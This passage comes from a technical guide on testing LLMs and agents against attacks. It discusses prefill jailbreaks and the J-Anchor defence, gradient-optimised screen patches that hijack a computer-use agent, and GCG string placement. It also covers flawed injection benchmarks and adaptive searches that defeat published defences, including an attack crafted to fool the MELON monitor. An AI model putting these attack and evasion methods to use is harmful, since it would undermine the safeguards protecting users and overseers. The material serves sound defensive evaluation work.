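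Someone who runs the weights can also edit them, so even full control of the input understates what this attacker can do. Struppek and colleagues tested three models edited to suppress refusals. Without any prefill, these models complied with 78% to 98% of the requests, about as many as the original models did when the attacker could use all 23 kinds of prefill.

### A defence that restores refusal

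*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) measured two signals in a model's internal activations as it processed a prefill, one associated with refusing and one with recognising harm. Both weakened as the prefill got longer. The refusal signal fell to the level seen with harmless requests, but the harm signal stayed above that level. The model still represented the request as harmful but had lost most of its tendency to refuse.

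Their defence, J-Anchor, measures both signals at the marker that opens the model's turn, just before the prefill. The model processes text from left to right, so the prefill can't change this measurement. If the signals are strong enough to suggest a harmful request, J-Anchor sets a target for the refusal signal and raises the signal whenever it drops too low, both during the prefill and while the model writes. J-Anchor doesn't change the model's parameters.

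The tests covered four models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of harmful requests. A short fixed prefill succeeded on 54% to 89% of requests without the defence and on at most 5% with it. Prefills of 500 tokens, taken from another model's harmful answers, succeeded on 82% to 94% without the defence. With it, they succeeded on at most 2.5% for three of the models, but on up to 11.5% for Qwen3-8B. The defence increased refusals of harmless requests by at most 5.3 percentage points.

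These results come from attacks that did not take J-Anchor into account. Anyone who can write the start of the reply can usually also write the user turn, which comes before the point where J-Anchor takes its measurement. An attacker could search for a wording of the request that keeps both signals low, so that the defence never switches on, and then add a prefill. Yang, Zhao and Li do not report testing this. The fixed prefill was also a general phrase, although the study of open-weight models had found that prefills written for a particular topic or model work better.

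J-Anchor is part of the software that runs the model, so anyone with their own copy of the model can leave it out. It can protect against an attacker who can set the start of the reply but can't change that software, such as a customer of a hosted service that permits prefill.

### Which hosted services permit prefill

Support for prefill, which means ending a request with a partly written reply, varies by provider and model and changes over time. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 and 5.5 return an error if a request uses prefill, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older models accept it. Anthropic also lists Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as rejecting it.

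Other services offer a feature that lets the caller write the start of the model's answer. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* offers this in a test version and has a separate field for the model's thinking. Huawei Cloud (2026) documents a similar option for its hosted models. Developers use such features for harmless purposes, such as completing code or making a reply start in a fixed format.

Second-hand lists of prefill support are unreliable. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a help page for a library that connects to many providers, lists Anthropic as supporting prefill and does not mention that newer Claude models reject it. A tester should look up the exact model in the provider's own documentation, then send one harmless request that ends with half a sentence. The model may continue the sentence, the service may return an error, or the model may start a new reply as if the half-sentence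 were part of the earlier conversation.

This check applies to the programming interface, which developers use. The employee in the email example has only the side panel. But if the panel's code in the browser assembles the whole conversation and the company's server passes it on unchecked, an employee with some technical skill could add a partly written reply. The model provider's check then determines whether the employee can write in this region of the input.

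When prefill is blocked, a user can still quote a reply that the model supposedly began. Anthropic suggests something similar to developers who want the model to continue an interrupted answer, which is to put the partial answer in the user message and ask the model to carry on. But that text is in the user turn, and the model still generates its own reply from the first token. A test of quoted replies therefore tests the user turn and doesn't show how the model would respond to prefill.

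### Image patches on a screen

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Anyone whose picture appears on the screen can therefore write part of the model's input, even if they have had no contact with the user. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) studied what an attacker could do with such a picture.

Their agent takes a screenshot, and a program called a screen parser draws numbered boxes around the buttons, text and images and describes each item in words. A Llama 3.2 Vision model, which handles both text and images, receives the marked screenshot, the descriptions, the user's request and notes on earlier steps. It outputs mouse and keyboard commands, which the computer carries out.

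The attacker could change about one-seventh of the screenshot, either in the middle of the desktop background or in the picture of a social media post. Each pixel in this area could change only slightly, so the picture still looked normal to a person. By the inclusion argument, this attacker can do no more damage than one who can set the same area to any pixel values, or one who can make equally small changes to the whole screen.

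Aichberger and colleagues first chose the exact text they wanted the model to produce, a short series of commands that either opened a certain website or filled up the computer's memory. They then used the model's gradients to adjust the patch step by step, making that text more likely. After every step, they undid any change outside the patch, rounded the pixel values to whole numbers and reduced any pixel change that was too large. They stopped when the model gave each token of the text a probability above 99%.

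Two of the constraints come from how the picture is processed before it reaches the model. The software shrinks the screenshot, so Aichberger and colleagues included an approximation of the shrinking in their optimisation. The parser's boxes could also cover part of the patch, so the researchers placed the patch in an area without boxes and checked regularly that the altered picture did not cause new ones to appear.

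Some patches were made for a single request and screen, and others for all combinations of 12 requests and 12 screens. An attack counted as successful only if the model produced the chosen text exactly. The ranges below cover both patch positions, both sets of commands and two settings for how randomly the model picks its tokens.

| Conditions when the agent met the patch | Patch made for one request and one screen | Patch made for 12 requests and 12 screens |
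|---|---|---|
| Same requests and screens as in the optimisation | 100% | 90–100% |
| New requests, same screen | 31–100% | – |
| Same request, new screens | 0% | – |
| New requests and new screens | – | 75–100% |
| New requests, new screens and a different parser | – | 24–98% |

The broader patches also worked when the agent reached the social media site after several steps of an ordinary task, though less reliably. They succeeded in 38% to 67% of cases on new screens.

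The attacker needed the model's weights. One patch, optimised jointly for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, worked on those versions but failed on a fourth from the same series. The tests also assumed that no desktop icon covered the patch and that the attacker's post was at the top of the feed. A website might also recompress an uploaded picture, which would change some of the pixels. Aichberger and colleagues mention recompression as a possible defence but leave measuring its effect to later work.

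### What an attacker loses by not seeing the rest

The zero in the table shows what can happen when an attacker has not seen the rest of the input. The patch had the same pixels and position as before, but the icons or posts around it were different.

The worst-case error assumes an attacker who sees each input in advance. For one who doesn't, the maximum moves outside the average. If *a* is the attacker's content, *u* the rest of the input and *s*(*a*, *u*) the probability that the attack succeeds, the best possible success rates are:

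- with read access: average over *u* of [ max over *a* of *s*(*a*, *u*) ]
- without read access: max over *a* of [ average over *u* of *s*(*a*, *u*) ]

Suppose half of the employees ask the assistant to summarise an email and the other half ask it to draft a reply. One hostile text always works for summaries and never for replies, another always works for replies and never for summaries, and no text works for both. An attacker with read access to the request can choose the matching text and succeed 100% of the time. Without read access, the success rate is 50%.

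The loss is often smaller than this, because an attacker can practise on inputs that resemble the hidden one. Aichberger and colleagues needed 600 optimisation steps to make a desktop patch that worked for one request and one screen, and 20,000 to make one that worked for all the combinations they optimised on. For a social media post, they needed 3,000 and 28,000 steps. Each step also took more computation, because it used eight combinations at once. Optimising on many combinations raised the success rate on new screens from 0% to at least 75%, so the attacker could use more computation instead of seeing the victim's screen.

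A tester therefore has to decide what information the attack can use while it runs. If the attack optimises a separate text for every user request, its success rate overstates what a sender who can't see the requests could achieve. If it optimises the text on only one request and the tester then tries that text on others, the rate may greatly understate what a sender could achieve by practising on a few dozen. Optimising the text on one set of typical requests and scoring it on another matches a real sender most closely.

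### Why secrecy is harder to rely on than integrity

A claim about a limited region of the input usually assumes *integrity*, meaning that the attacker can't change the rest of the input. Sometimes it also assumes *secrecy*, meaning that the attacker doesn't know what the rest contains, and this assumption is much easier to get wrong.

An attacker can benefit from an approximate guess at hidden text, as the 12 practice screens show, but even a good guess at the system prompt doesn't help anyone change it. If one employee gets the assistant to repeat its system prompt and posts the result online, every later attacker can read it, whereas a server that checks who may edit the prompt repeats that check at every attempt. The secret text is also in the input of a system that produces text from its input, often for the people who are not supposed to see it.

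Integrity can fail too, for example when too many people can edit the handbook, but a tester can check who has editing rights. There is no such record of who has seen or guessed a prompt, so a sensible default is to let the attacker read any fixed text the product uses for everyone, such as the system prompt, and to hide only what differs from case to case, such as the user's request.

The same reasoning applies to knowledge of a defence. Russinovich gave the attacker the exact adjustment that CounterSteer makes to the model's activations, to test whether the defence depended on secrecy. Attacks that used gradients through the defended model succeeded in at most 2 of 52 cases, which suggests that it does not. But a search that used only the model's outputs and tried different phrasings of the injected instruction broke 3 of 18 development samples. The two sets of cases are small and not directly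 comparable, but the better-informed attack was not clearly stronger, so its low success rate does not establish that other attacks a sender might try would rarely succeed.

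## Choosing the position, length and number of attacked regions

Suppose the tracing shows that an outside sender can write one email and nothing else. A test that always adds 20 tokens after the last line of the email respects that limit, but its choice of position, length and number of regions is arbitrary. It omits attacks in the subject line or between two ordinary paragraphs, 300-word attacks, and instructions split between the greeting and the signature.

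Some limits on the position, length and number of attacked regions come from the product, and these belong in the test. A web form may accept only 200 characters, and a shop may allow each customer one review. If the software cuts emails off after 2,000 tokens, a string at the end of a longer email never reaches the model. A limit that comes only from the default settings of an attack, such as GCG's 20-token suffix, needs a separate justification.

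### Prefixes and suffixes in chat models

Eddoubi and colleagues tested how much the position of the attack string matters on five chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They drew 100 harmful requests at random from AdvBench, a public test set, and ran GCG twice on each model, once with the string before the request and once with it after. They then tried each string in both positions without optimising it again. GPT-4 judged the replies.

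| Model | Prefix string, tried as prefix | Prefix string, tried in both places | Suffix string, tried as suffix | Suffix string, tried in both places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Neither prefixes nor suffixes are always the stronger attack. Qwen2.5 was more vulnerable to prefixes and Mistral to suffixes, while the gaps for DeepSeek and Llama 2 were too small to mean much with 100 requests. A tester who used only suffixes would have reported 45% for Qwen2.5 and missed the 60% reached with prefixes.

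The rise from 83% to 99% on Vicuna is harder to interpret, because trying the string in a second place also gives the attacker a second attempt. A fair control would make the second attempt in the same place, for example with a prefix from a second GCG run. If that also raised the rate to 99%, the gain would come from the second attempt and not from the change of position. Without such a control, we can conclude only that the freedom to move the string added at most 16 percentage points.

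The study's transfer results allow a fairer comparison. Eddoubi and colleagues tried each model's strings on the other four models, with one attempt in each position. Strings optimised as suffixes on Llama 2 succeeded against Vicuna on 24% of requests when placed at the end, and on 73% when placed at the end, the front or both. They must therefore have worked at the front on at least 49% of requests, about twice as many as at the end. Suffixes from the other three models succeeded on 15% to 25% of requests at the end and on at least 36% to 44% at the front. Position made a difference for Vicuna, but a control with random strings would be needed to show whether the optimised text mattered or whether almost any clutter before the request would work.

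All five models date from 2023 or 2024 and are small by current standards. The results show that position can matter a great deal, but a tester can't use them to predict which position will be worst for a new model. *SlotGCG* (2026) also reports, from experiments on 50 AdvBench requests, that success depends on where the adversarial tokens are placed, including positions between the start and end of the prompt.

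Position can also affect how well attacks are detected. Language models use *attention* to weigh how much each earlier token contributes to processing the current one. Eddoubi and colleagues found that the model's later layers gave a lot of attention to the adversarial string in successful suffix attacks, while most layers gave more attention to the request itself in successful prefix attacks. A detector that looks for a string with unusually high attention in the later layers might therefore catch suffixes but miss prefixes.

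### Training against suffixes and testing elsewhere

A developer who trains a model to resist suffix attacks wants it to resist attacks anywhere in the input. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested whether this resistance carries over to other positions. They used language models turned into classifiers, for example to decide whether an email is spam. Their main models were Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

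They used *adversarial training*, which means attacking the model and then training it on the attacked examples with the correct labels. In each round they ran GCG against the current model to make 200 new examples with 10-token suffixes, then trained it on a mixture of attacked and clean text. After enough rounds, suffix attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on models of every size.

They then moved the 10-token string away from the end of the email. When it sat 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. When it came at the start, no model size resisted it reliably. The 90% position is the less demanding test, because in a 300-token email the string is only about 30 tokens from the end.

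The effect of model size also depended on the task. The robustness of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters transferred to the new position when the model classified spam, but not when it did the harder task of judging which of two conversations was more harmless. A developer therefore can't assume that a model above some size will be safe against infixes on every task.

Howe and colleagues ran the prefix attack with only one random seed because of the computation it required, so the result could vary more than it appears to. A language model processes text from left to right and can reuse its stored results for any text before the first change. If GCG changes a 10-token string at the end of a 500-token email, the model must process only about 10 tokens for each candidate. If the string is at the start, the model must process all 510, roughly 50 times as many. Suffixes therefore take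 the least computation to test. The extra computation for other positions may deter a tester with hundreds of cases more than an attacker who needs only one success.

### Why a defence can change the worst position

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, used a similar design with a defence that requires less computation. They left the model's parameters unchanged and trained a small correction to its internal activations at the last 20 tokens of the input. During training, they disturbed these activations directly instead of searching for adversarial text.

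In the test of positions, a classifier with 1.4 billion parameters labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. GCG attacked 100 reviews, using 10 tokens and 10 steps. The infix was again 90% of the way through.

| Position of the string | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 97% | 26% |
| Infix | 58% | 34% |
| Prefix | 26% | 24% |

Before the defence was added, attacks succeeded far more often in the suffix than in any other position, so the suffix was a good choice for a tester with time for only one position. With the defence, attacks succeeded most often in the infix. A developer who still tested only suffixes would report a 26% success rate, although an attacker who can write anywhere in the review succeeds at least 34% of the time. The success rate for prefixes barely changed, so there is little evidence that the defence helps there.

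With only 100 reviews, the gap between 26% and 34% could be chance. A claim that covers the whole review should still use 34% until a larger test shows otherwise. The search also ran for only ten steps, so all six rates may be well below what a longer search would achieve.

The defence's 26% rate matches that of the version He and colleagues trained with attacks on the full model. Their main results are for a version that takes less compute to train because it uses attacks on a pruned copy of the model. Suffixes succeeded against that version 33% of the time, so infixes could also succeed against it more than 34% of the time.

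The way such a classifier computes its answer explains why late positions are strong without a defence. It takes the label from the activations at the final token, *T*. At each layer, attention gives that token a weighted sum of information from the whole input:

*o* = α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + … + α*ₜ**v**ₜ* + … + α_T *v*_T

Here *vₜ* is the information from token *t* and αₜ is its weight. A string at the start of a long review can influence the label only through the weights that later tokens give it, and it competes with the rest of the review for that weight because the weights add up to 1. A suffix that ends the input changes the final token, which also determines how the weights are distributed.

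He and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that correcting only the final token is not enough in general. If the attack has changed the activations at an earlier token by Δₜ, a disturbance of αₜ*W*Δₜ still reaches the final token, where *W* is the matrix that turns activations into the information *v*. They show that the total disturbance is at least the size of the sum of these terms, minus an allowance for changes in the weights and for the imperfect correction at the final token. The experiment agreed with the theory, as suffix attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the defence covered one token and 26% when it covered 20.

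This may also explain why the infix became the worst position. In a 300-token review, about 30 tokens follow the infix, so the whole string lies outside the 20 tokens that the defence corrects. He and colleagues' theoretical result for the 20-token version applies only if every attacked token lies within those 20. They suggest that future tests use attacks designed around where the defended tokens are.

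The argument for late positions is weaker for chat models. The marker that opens the model's turn comes after the user's text, so even a suffix can influence the first word of the reply only through attention. A prefix has the advantage that it can affect how the model processes every token of the request. These opposing effects may be why the five chat models showed no consistent order.

### Which component of a prompt is most vulnerable

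A tester can also choose positions by their function in the prompt. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, divided prompts into five components:

- the *role*, such as "You are a medical expert";
- the *directive*, which states the task;
- additional information;
- the output format;
- examples.

One study changed a single component of the input at a time and counted how often the answer was wrong or poor. It inserted symbols, substituted synonyms, deleted words, rewrote sentences or removed the whole component. The tests covered five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and four tasks: medical questions, translation, password strength and code generation.

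The directive was the most vulnerable component. Averaged over models and tasks, the four smaller changes succeeded about 60% to 61% of the time in the directive and 52% to 56% in the other components. Removing the directive raised the rate to 85%, but this is hardly an attack, since the model is then not told what task to do.

The differences look smaller when compared with the control group, which Zheng and colleagues describe as changes that affect no meaningful component. Even in that group, the smaller changes succeeded about 54% to 55% of the time. Changing the directive therefore added only 5 to 7 percentage points, and changing the role succeeded slightly less often than the control changes. Much of the reported success probably consists of mistakes that the models would have made anyway. Howe and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking only examples that the model already gets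 right.

Zheng and colleagues used ordinary errors and rewordings, so their ranking may not hold for optimised strings. A tester also can't use it to determine which components an attacker can write. In the email assistant, for example, an outside sender can't change the directive. The ranking is more useful for deciding which parts of a prompt a developer should protect from editing, or where a user who controls the whole prompt might begin an attack.

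### Length and number

The same number of tokens can be a small or a large part of the input. He et al. used 10-token suffixes on film reviews of 100 tokens or more and on a password-comparison task whose whole prompt has only 12 to 20 tokens. With one of the existing defences they tested for comparison, suffix attacks on the same 1.4-billion-parameter model succeeded 14% of the time on the reviews and 88% on the passwords. They attribute the difference to the relative length of the suffix. The tasks also differ in other ways, so to measure the effect of length, a tester should vary it within one task.

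If a defence is designed around a fixed length, the test should include strings shorter and longer than that length. For the 20-token defence, this means trying suffixes of 10, 20 and 40 tokens, because part of the 40-token suffix lies outside the corrected area. A drop in attack success from 20 to 40 tokens suggests robustness only if the search effort was increased for the longer suffix.

Comparing one 20-token string with four 20-token strings changes both the number of attacked places and the total length. To isolate the effect of number, the tester can split the same 20 tokens into two groups of 10 or four groups of five. A second test can use the real product's limits. For example, a seller with four accounts on a shopping site can post four full-length reviews, so it is realistic to give each review its own length limit.

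Attacking several regions together can succeed even when attacking each one alone fails, as with the three patches that broke classifier A. If a filter inspects each email separately, a sender could split an instruction across two emails, and neither half might look suspicious. Testing with one hostile email would never reveal this weakness, no matter how many positions were tried.

### Three ways to combine the results

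The average error and the union error of Tramèr and Boneh also apply to positions, and a third measure lies between them. With *s*(*i*, *p*) equal to 1 if the attack succeeds on test case *i* at position *p* and 0 if it fails, the three are:

- *average over positions*: the mean of *s*(*i*, *p*) over all cases and positions;
- *worst single position*: max over *p* of [ average over *i* of *s*(*i*, *p*) ];
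- *worst position per case*, the union error: average over *i* of [ max over *p* of *s*(*i*, *p*) ].

Suppose a tester attacks each of 100 requests three times, once at the start, once in the middle and once at the end. The attempts succeed on 30, 25 and 40 requests respectively, and at least one succeeds on 62 requests. As a control, the tester also makes three attempts at the end of each request, and at least one succeeds on 55 requests.

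| Measure | Result | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | 32% | Can't control where the text will appear |
| Worst single position | 40% | Must choose one position for every case |
| Worst position per case | 62% | Can try all three positions on each case |
| Three attempts at the end | 55% | Can retry, but only in one position |

Choosing the position seems to add 22 percentage points when the 62% is compared with a single attempt at the end, but it adds only 7 compared with the control of three attempts at the end.

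Using the worst position for each case suits a test where the attacker is a chatbot user, who can move the string after a refusal. If the attacker sends one email and gets no reply, the single position that is worst across all cases fits better.

When a study reports only the average attack success rate for each position, a reader can still estimate a range for the success rate when the worst position is chosen for each case. That rate is at least the highest average and at most the sum of the averages, or 100% if the sum is larger. For the film-review defence, the averages of 26%, 34% and 24% put it between 34% and 84%. Someone who ran both versions of GCG against Llama 2 and tried each string in both places would succeed on between 41% and 77% of requests. These ranges are wide because the averages don't show whether attacks at different positions succeeded on the same cases. A tester who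 saves the result for every case at each position can report the exact rate without running more attacks.

Choosing the highest of many measured rates also biases the result upward. If 20 positions each have a true success rate of 30% and the tester tries 100 cases at each, the highest measured rate will typically be around 39% by chance alone. To report a rate for the worst single position, the tester should therefore choose the position on one set of cases and measure its rate on another.

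### A procedure for the sweep

Testing 10 positions with three lengths and three numbers of places requires 90 searches per case. A tester can reduce this to 16 by varying one property at a time:

1. **List the product's own limits.** Write down where the attacker can place text, how much of it reaches the model and how many separate places the attacker can use.
2. **Choose about 10 positions.** Include the start, the end, several points between them and both sides of any internal boundary, such as the line between a new message and a quoted one. Record what comes before and after the string in the final input, because names can mislead. The "suffix" in Howe and colleagues' tests, for example, came before the word "Answer:".
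3. **Give every position equal attempts.** Use the same string length, number of search steps and number of fresh starts at each. Equal computing time would favour suffixes, since each step costs less there.
4. **Move the finished strings.** Try each string in all the other positions too. This takes one query per position instead of a new search, and it found many additional successes on Vicuna. Count these queries as attempts.
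5. **Vary the length.** Try two more lengths at each of the two worst positions. Keep any shorter string that works.
6. **Vary the number of places.** Split the same total length between two places and then four, using the positions that did best alone. Add a test with the product's real allowance if it lets the attacker write more in total.
7. **Report the results by case and by position.** Give the success rate for each position, length and number, the share of cases that any of them broke, and the total number of attempts behind that share. Include a control that spends the same number of attempts in one position.

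This shorter sweep can miss settings that work only in combination, such as a long string in a position where short ones fail. Running a few searches with randomly chosen combinations can catch some of these. If they break cases that the sweep did not, the tester should extend the sweep before reporting a worst case. The tester should also repeat the sweep of positions after adding or changing a defence, because the worst position may have changed.

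## Checking that the test gives the stated access and searches hard enough

The code that inserts the attacker's text into the chosen region may give the attacker more or less access than the written threat model does. Even with the right access, the attack may search so poorly that it misses most of the inputs that would work. Either problem changes the attack success rate even though the model stays the same.

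### Narrow region or weak search

A low attack success rate can mean that the model is robust, that the region tested was too small to contain the attacks people really use, or that the search missed successful attacks inside that region. Testers often confuse the last two problems because both produce a low rate, but they need different fixes.

Suppose a tester attacks two email assistants. The tester controls either the body of one email or the whole email, including the subject line and attachments. The tester either tries one fixed text or searches at length for a text that works. The figures are made up.

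| Assistant and region | Fixed text | Long search |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1, body only | 3% | 55% |
| Assistant 1, whole email | 4% | 58% |
| Assistant 2, body only | 3% | 5% |
| Assistant 2, whole email | 4% | 50% |

The two assistants look identical when tested with the fixed text. The attack's 3% success rate against Assistant 1 was due to a weak search, because a long search of the same region reaches 55%. Against Assistant 2, a longer search of the body gains almost nothing, but searching the whole email reaches 50%. The fixed text misses this weakness too, because its success rate rises by only one point when the region is widened. A tester should therefore strengthen the search before concluding that a wider region makes no difference.

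### How a benchmark put the attacker's tool into the agent's plan

Agent Security Bench is a public benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools. The agent splits the user's task into at least two stages and selects tools for each. Some of the available tools belong to the attacker, who tries to get the agent to call one by planting text in other tools' output. The benchmark counts any call to the attacker's tool as a successful attack.

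In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found a serious error in the benchmark's *harness*, the software that runs the test. After the agent had selected its tools, the harness added the attacker's tool to every stage. In one case, an agent acting as a financial analyst planned to use a market data tool and then a portfolio tool. The harness changed the plan so that both stages listed both tools, plus the attacker's tool, LoanFraud. Anyone reading the log would think the agent had chosen LoanFraud.

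The harness had in effect let the attacker write to the agent's plan, which someone who can only plant text in tool output cannot do. Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected this by letting the agent choose freely from the full list of tools, which still included the attacker's. The table shows success rates for undefended models under an attack that combines all of the benchmark's injection techniques in one text.

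| Model | Harness adds the attacker's tool | Agent chooses its own tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.6% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.9% | 10.8% |

Their summary gives GPT-4o's original rate as 73.6%, but their detailed results list that figure for GPT-4o with a defence that puts delimiters around tool output. Without a defence, the rate was 67.5%, still about seven times the corrected rate.

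Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that most of the original success came from the harness rather than the agent's vulnerability. That is true of GPT-4o but not of Llama, whose rate fell by only 10 percentage points. They also observed that Llama tended to call every available tool at every stage. Such an agent may call the attacker's tool even without planted text, so the 52.9% may overstate the effect of the injection. A control run with the attacker's tool available but no planted text would show by how much.

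### One planted text or several copies

*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out another problem with the same harness. An agent that calls several tools receives several outputs, or *observations*. The paper defines the attacker as someone who can add text to one of them, but the released code of Agent Security Bench appends the attacker's text to every observation except the last.

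An attacker whose text appears in four observations has four chances to succeed. If each copy had an independent 10% chance of working, at least one would work 34% of the time. Real copies are not independent, so the rate could be lower if a model that ignores the first copy also ignores the others, or higher if repetition makes the instruction more convincing. Measuring how much the extra copies matter requires a test with a single copy. Several copies are realistic if the attacker controls a source that the agent reads at every step, but not if the attacker sends one email.

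Hou and colleagues tested their own attack on Agent Security Bench and on OpenClaw-IPI, a new benchmark in which the attacker's text enters exactly one observation. The two sets of results may therefore describe attackers with different access. OpenClaw-IPI limits where the attacker can write, but it lets the attacker see the user's instruction before writing the text, which a stranger who emails an assistant usually can't do. The benchmark also counts every technical breakdown as a failed attack, so an unreliable system would look more robust than it is.

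### Injections that delete part of the task

AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark in which agents work with simulated bank accounts, Slack channels, travel bookings and office files. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some of its injections replace information the agent needs. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, but the attacker's text has overwritten the items and the amount due, so even an agent that completely ignores the attacker can't pay it.

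Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved these injections and also corrected some overly strict checks of whether the agent had finished the user's task. The attack success rate for GPT-4o without a defence stayed at about 34%, but the share of user tasks it completed under attack rose from 61% to 72%. The errors had therefore made agents look less useful under attack without making them look less secure. Because they made both corrections at once, it is unclear how much of the 11-point rise came from fixing the overwriting.

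The test harness should replace existing text only if the attacker in the threat model could do so. For example, a fraudster who writes the whole bill can leave out the amount, but someone who can only add a comment to another company's bill can't remove it.

### Choosing where strangers can write

A benchmark can also start from the channels that bring strangers' text to an agent. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, ran an agent called OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with live test accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They placed attacks on seven *surfaces*, their term for the channels through which text reaches the agent:

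- group chats on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, where an unverified participant mentions the agent in a message;
- an email in the agent's Gmail inbox;
- a to-do file on the machine's disk;
- a public code repository that the agent downloads or installs;
- a tutorial posted on a public website.

For each surface, Zhao and colleagues describe how the text gets to the agent, so a reader can judge whether a stranger could put it there. Anyone can send an email or post a tutorial, but getting a file onto the disk takes an extra step, such as persuading someone to download it. A claim based on that surface should state this condition.

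Attacks succeeded in 10.7% to 29.6% of the benchmark's 169 test cases, depending on which of five models from late 2025 or early 2026 ran the agent. These totals don't show that all 15 group chat attacks, five on each platform, succeeded against every model. For the model with the lowest total, 10.7% is 18 successes, of which 15 came from group chats and only three from the other 154 cases.

If all seven surfaces had equal weight, this model's success rate would be at least 43%, because the attacks always worked on three of them. Email, the file and the tutorial account for 150 cases because Zhao and colleagues tested every combination of ten attack techniques and five goals on each of those surfaces. An average over test cases therefore depends on how many cases the benchmark has for each surface, which may have little to do with where attackers are active.

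The group chats also show that a channel's name is not enough to identify a region of the input. Zhao and colleagues treat chat messages as untrusted, but note that an agent's software may pass them to the model in a role that carries instructions. A stranger's message could then reach the model as if it were a user request, which would give the attacker more power than placing text inside a tool result.

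LivePI counts an attack as successful only if the planted text affected what the agent did and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judges this, and where the goal has a concrete effect, Zhao and colleagues also check evidence such as sent emails and transaction records. An agent that called the attacker's tool for some other reason would therefore not count as broken.

### Stronger searches in the same region

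The clearest evidence that weak searches can make defences look strong comes from Nasr and colleagues, who presented their work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using four kinds of search:

- *Gradient-based search* was ordinary GCG, which they used against only one defence.
- *Reinforcement learning* used a language model to propose attack texts. The model saw the defended system's output and a score, then tried again, for five rounds per session. They ran 32 sessions per case and trained the model to favour texts that scored well.
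- *Evolutionary search* used a language model to rewrite promising earlier texts, while another model rated the results from 1 to 10. It could make up to 800 queries per case.
- *Human attackers* were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they expected to work best against each defence, and the benchmarks also differed between defences. The results therefore can't be used to rank the 12 defences or the four kinds of search.

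Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. The table gives success rates on AgentDojo, first for the benchmark's fixed attack and then for the evolutionary search.

| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
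|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |

The rise from 1% to above 95% mentioned earlier doesn't hold for every model. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama already trained to resist injections. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search reached only 47% and 69%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this. It is plausible, since they ran the search only once per case and results varied a lot between runs.

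The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so it couldn't show whether a defence helped. The evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time against the same undefended model. A confidence interval would not have revealed the problem, because the 95% upper limit for zero successes in 80 cases, about 3.7%, applies only to the attack the tester used.

We can attribute the increase to the search only if both attacks controlled the same part of the input. Nasr and colleagues imply that they did, but don't say so directly. They describe the attacker's text as untrusted input that goes into the result of a tool call, which is also where AgentDojo's fixed attack goes. The wording, the number of attempts and the feedback all changed. The search had access to the agent's responses and, when it attacked a filter, to the filter's confidence score, which a stranger sending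 an email normally can't see.

The search often needed few attempts. The median number of queries before the first success was 13 or 14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether it had no defence or either of these two. For GPT-5 Mini it was between 38 and 74, excluding cases where the search never succeeded. An attacker with an account on the same product could make that many attempts in private before sending the first hostile email.

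StruQ trains a model to follow instructions in one part of the prompt and treat the other part as data. Nasr and colleagues let the reinforcement learning attack add a prefix to the data, but gave it no access to the part reserved for instructions. The attack tried to make the model print a chosen phrase and succeeded in every case they tested, often by imitating a system prompt.

Automated scoring can exaggerate such results. In the StruQ experiments, the attack got a high score by repeating a string many times, which made the model likely to repeat it too. This was only weak evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues report that they checked all their attacks by hand to rule out successes of this kind. Making a model print a phrase is also a different goal from making an agent send an email, so the StruQ result doesn't give a success rate for agents.

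Their attack on a defence called MELON shows the effect of knowing the defence when the attacker's access stays the same. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON flags the call as the result of an injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, with the attacker's text in a tool output both times, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked and 95% of the time with full information. The informed search produced instructions that told the agent to ignore them if its task was to summarise.

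Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks could not have succeeded on most of the selected tasks.

### From 0% to 30% against one defence

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own defence, the Sanitizer. It uses a language model to rewrite each tool output without instructions unrelated to the user's task. With GPT-4o, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded essentially 0% of the time against it.

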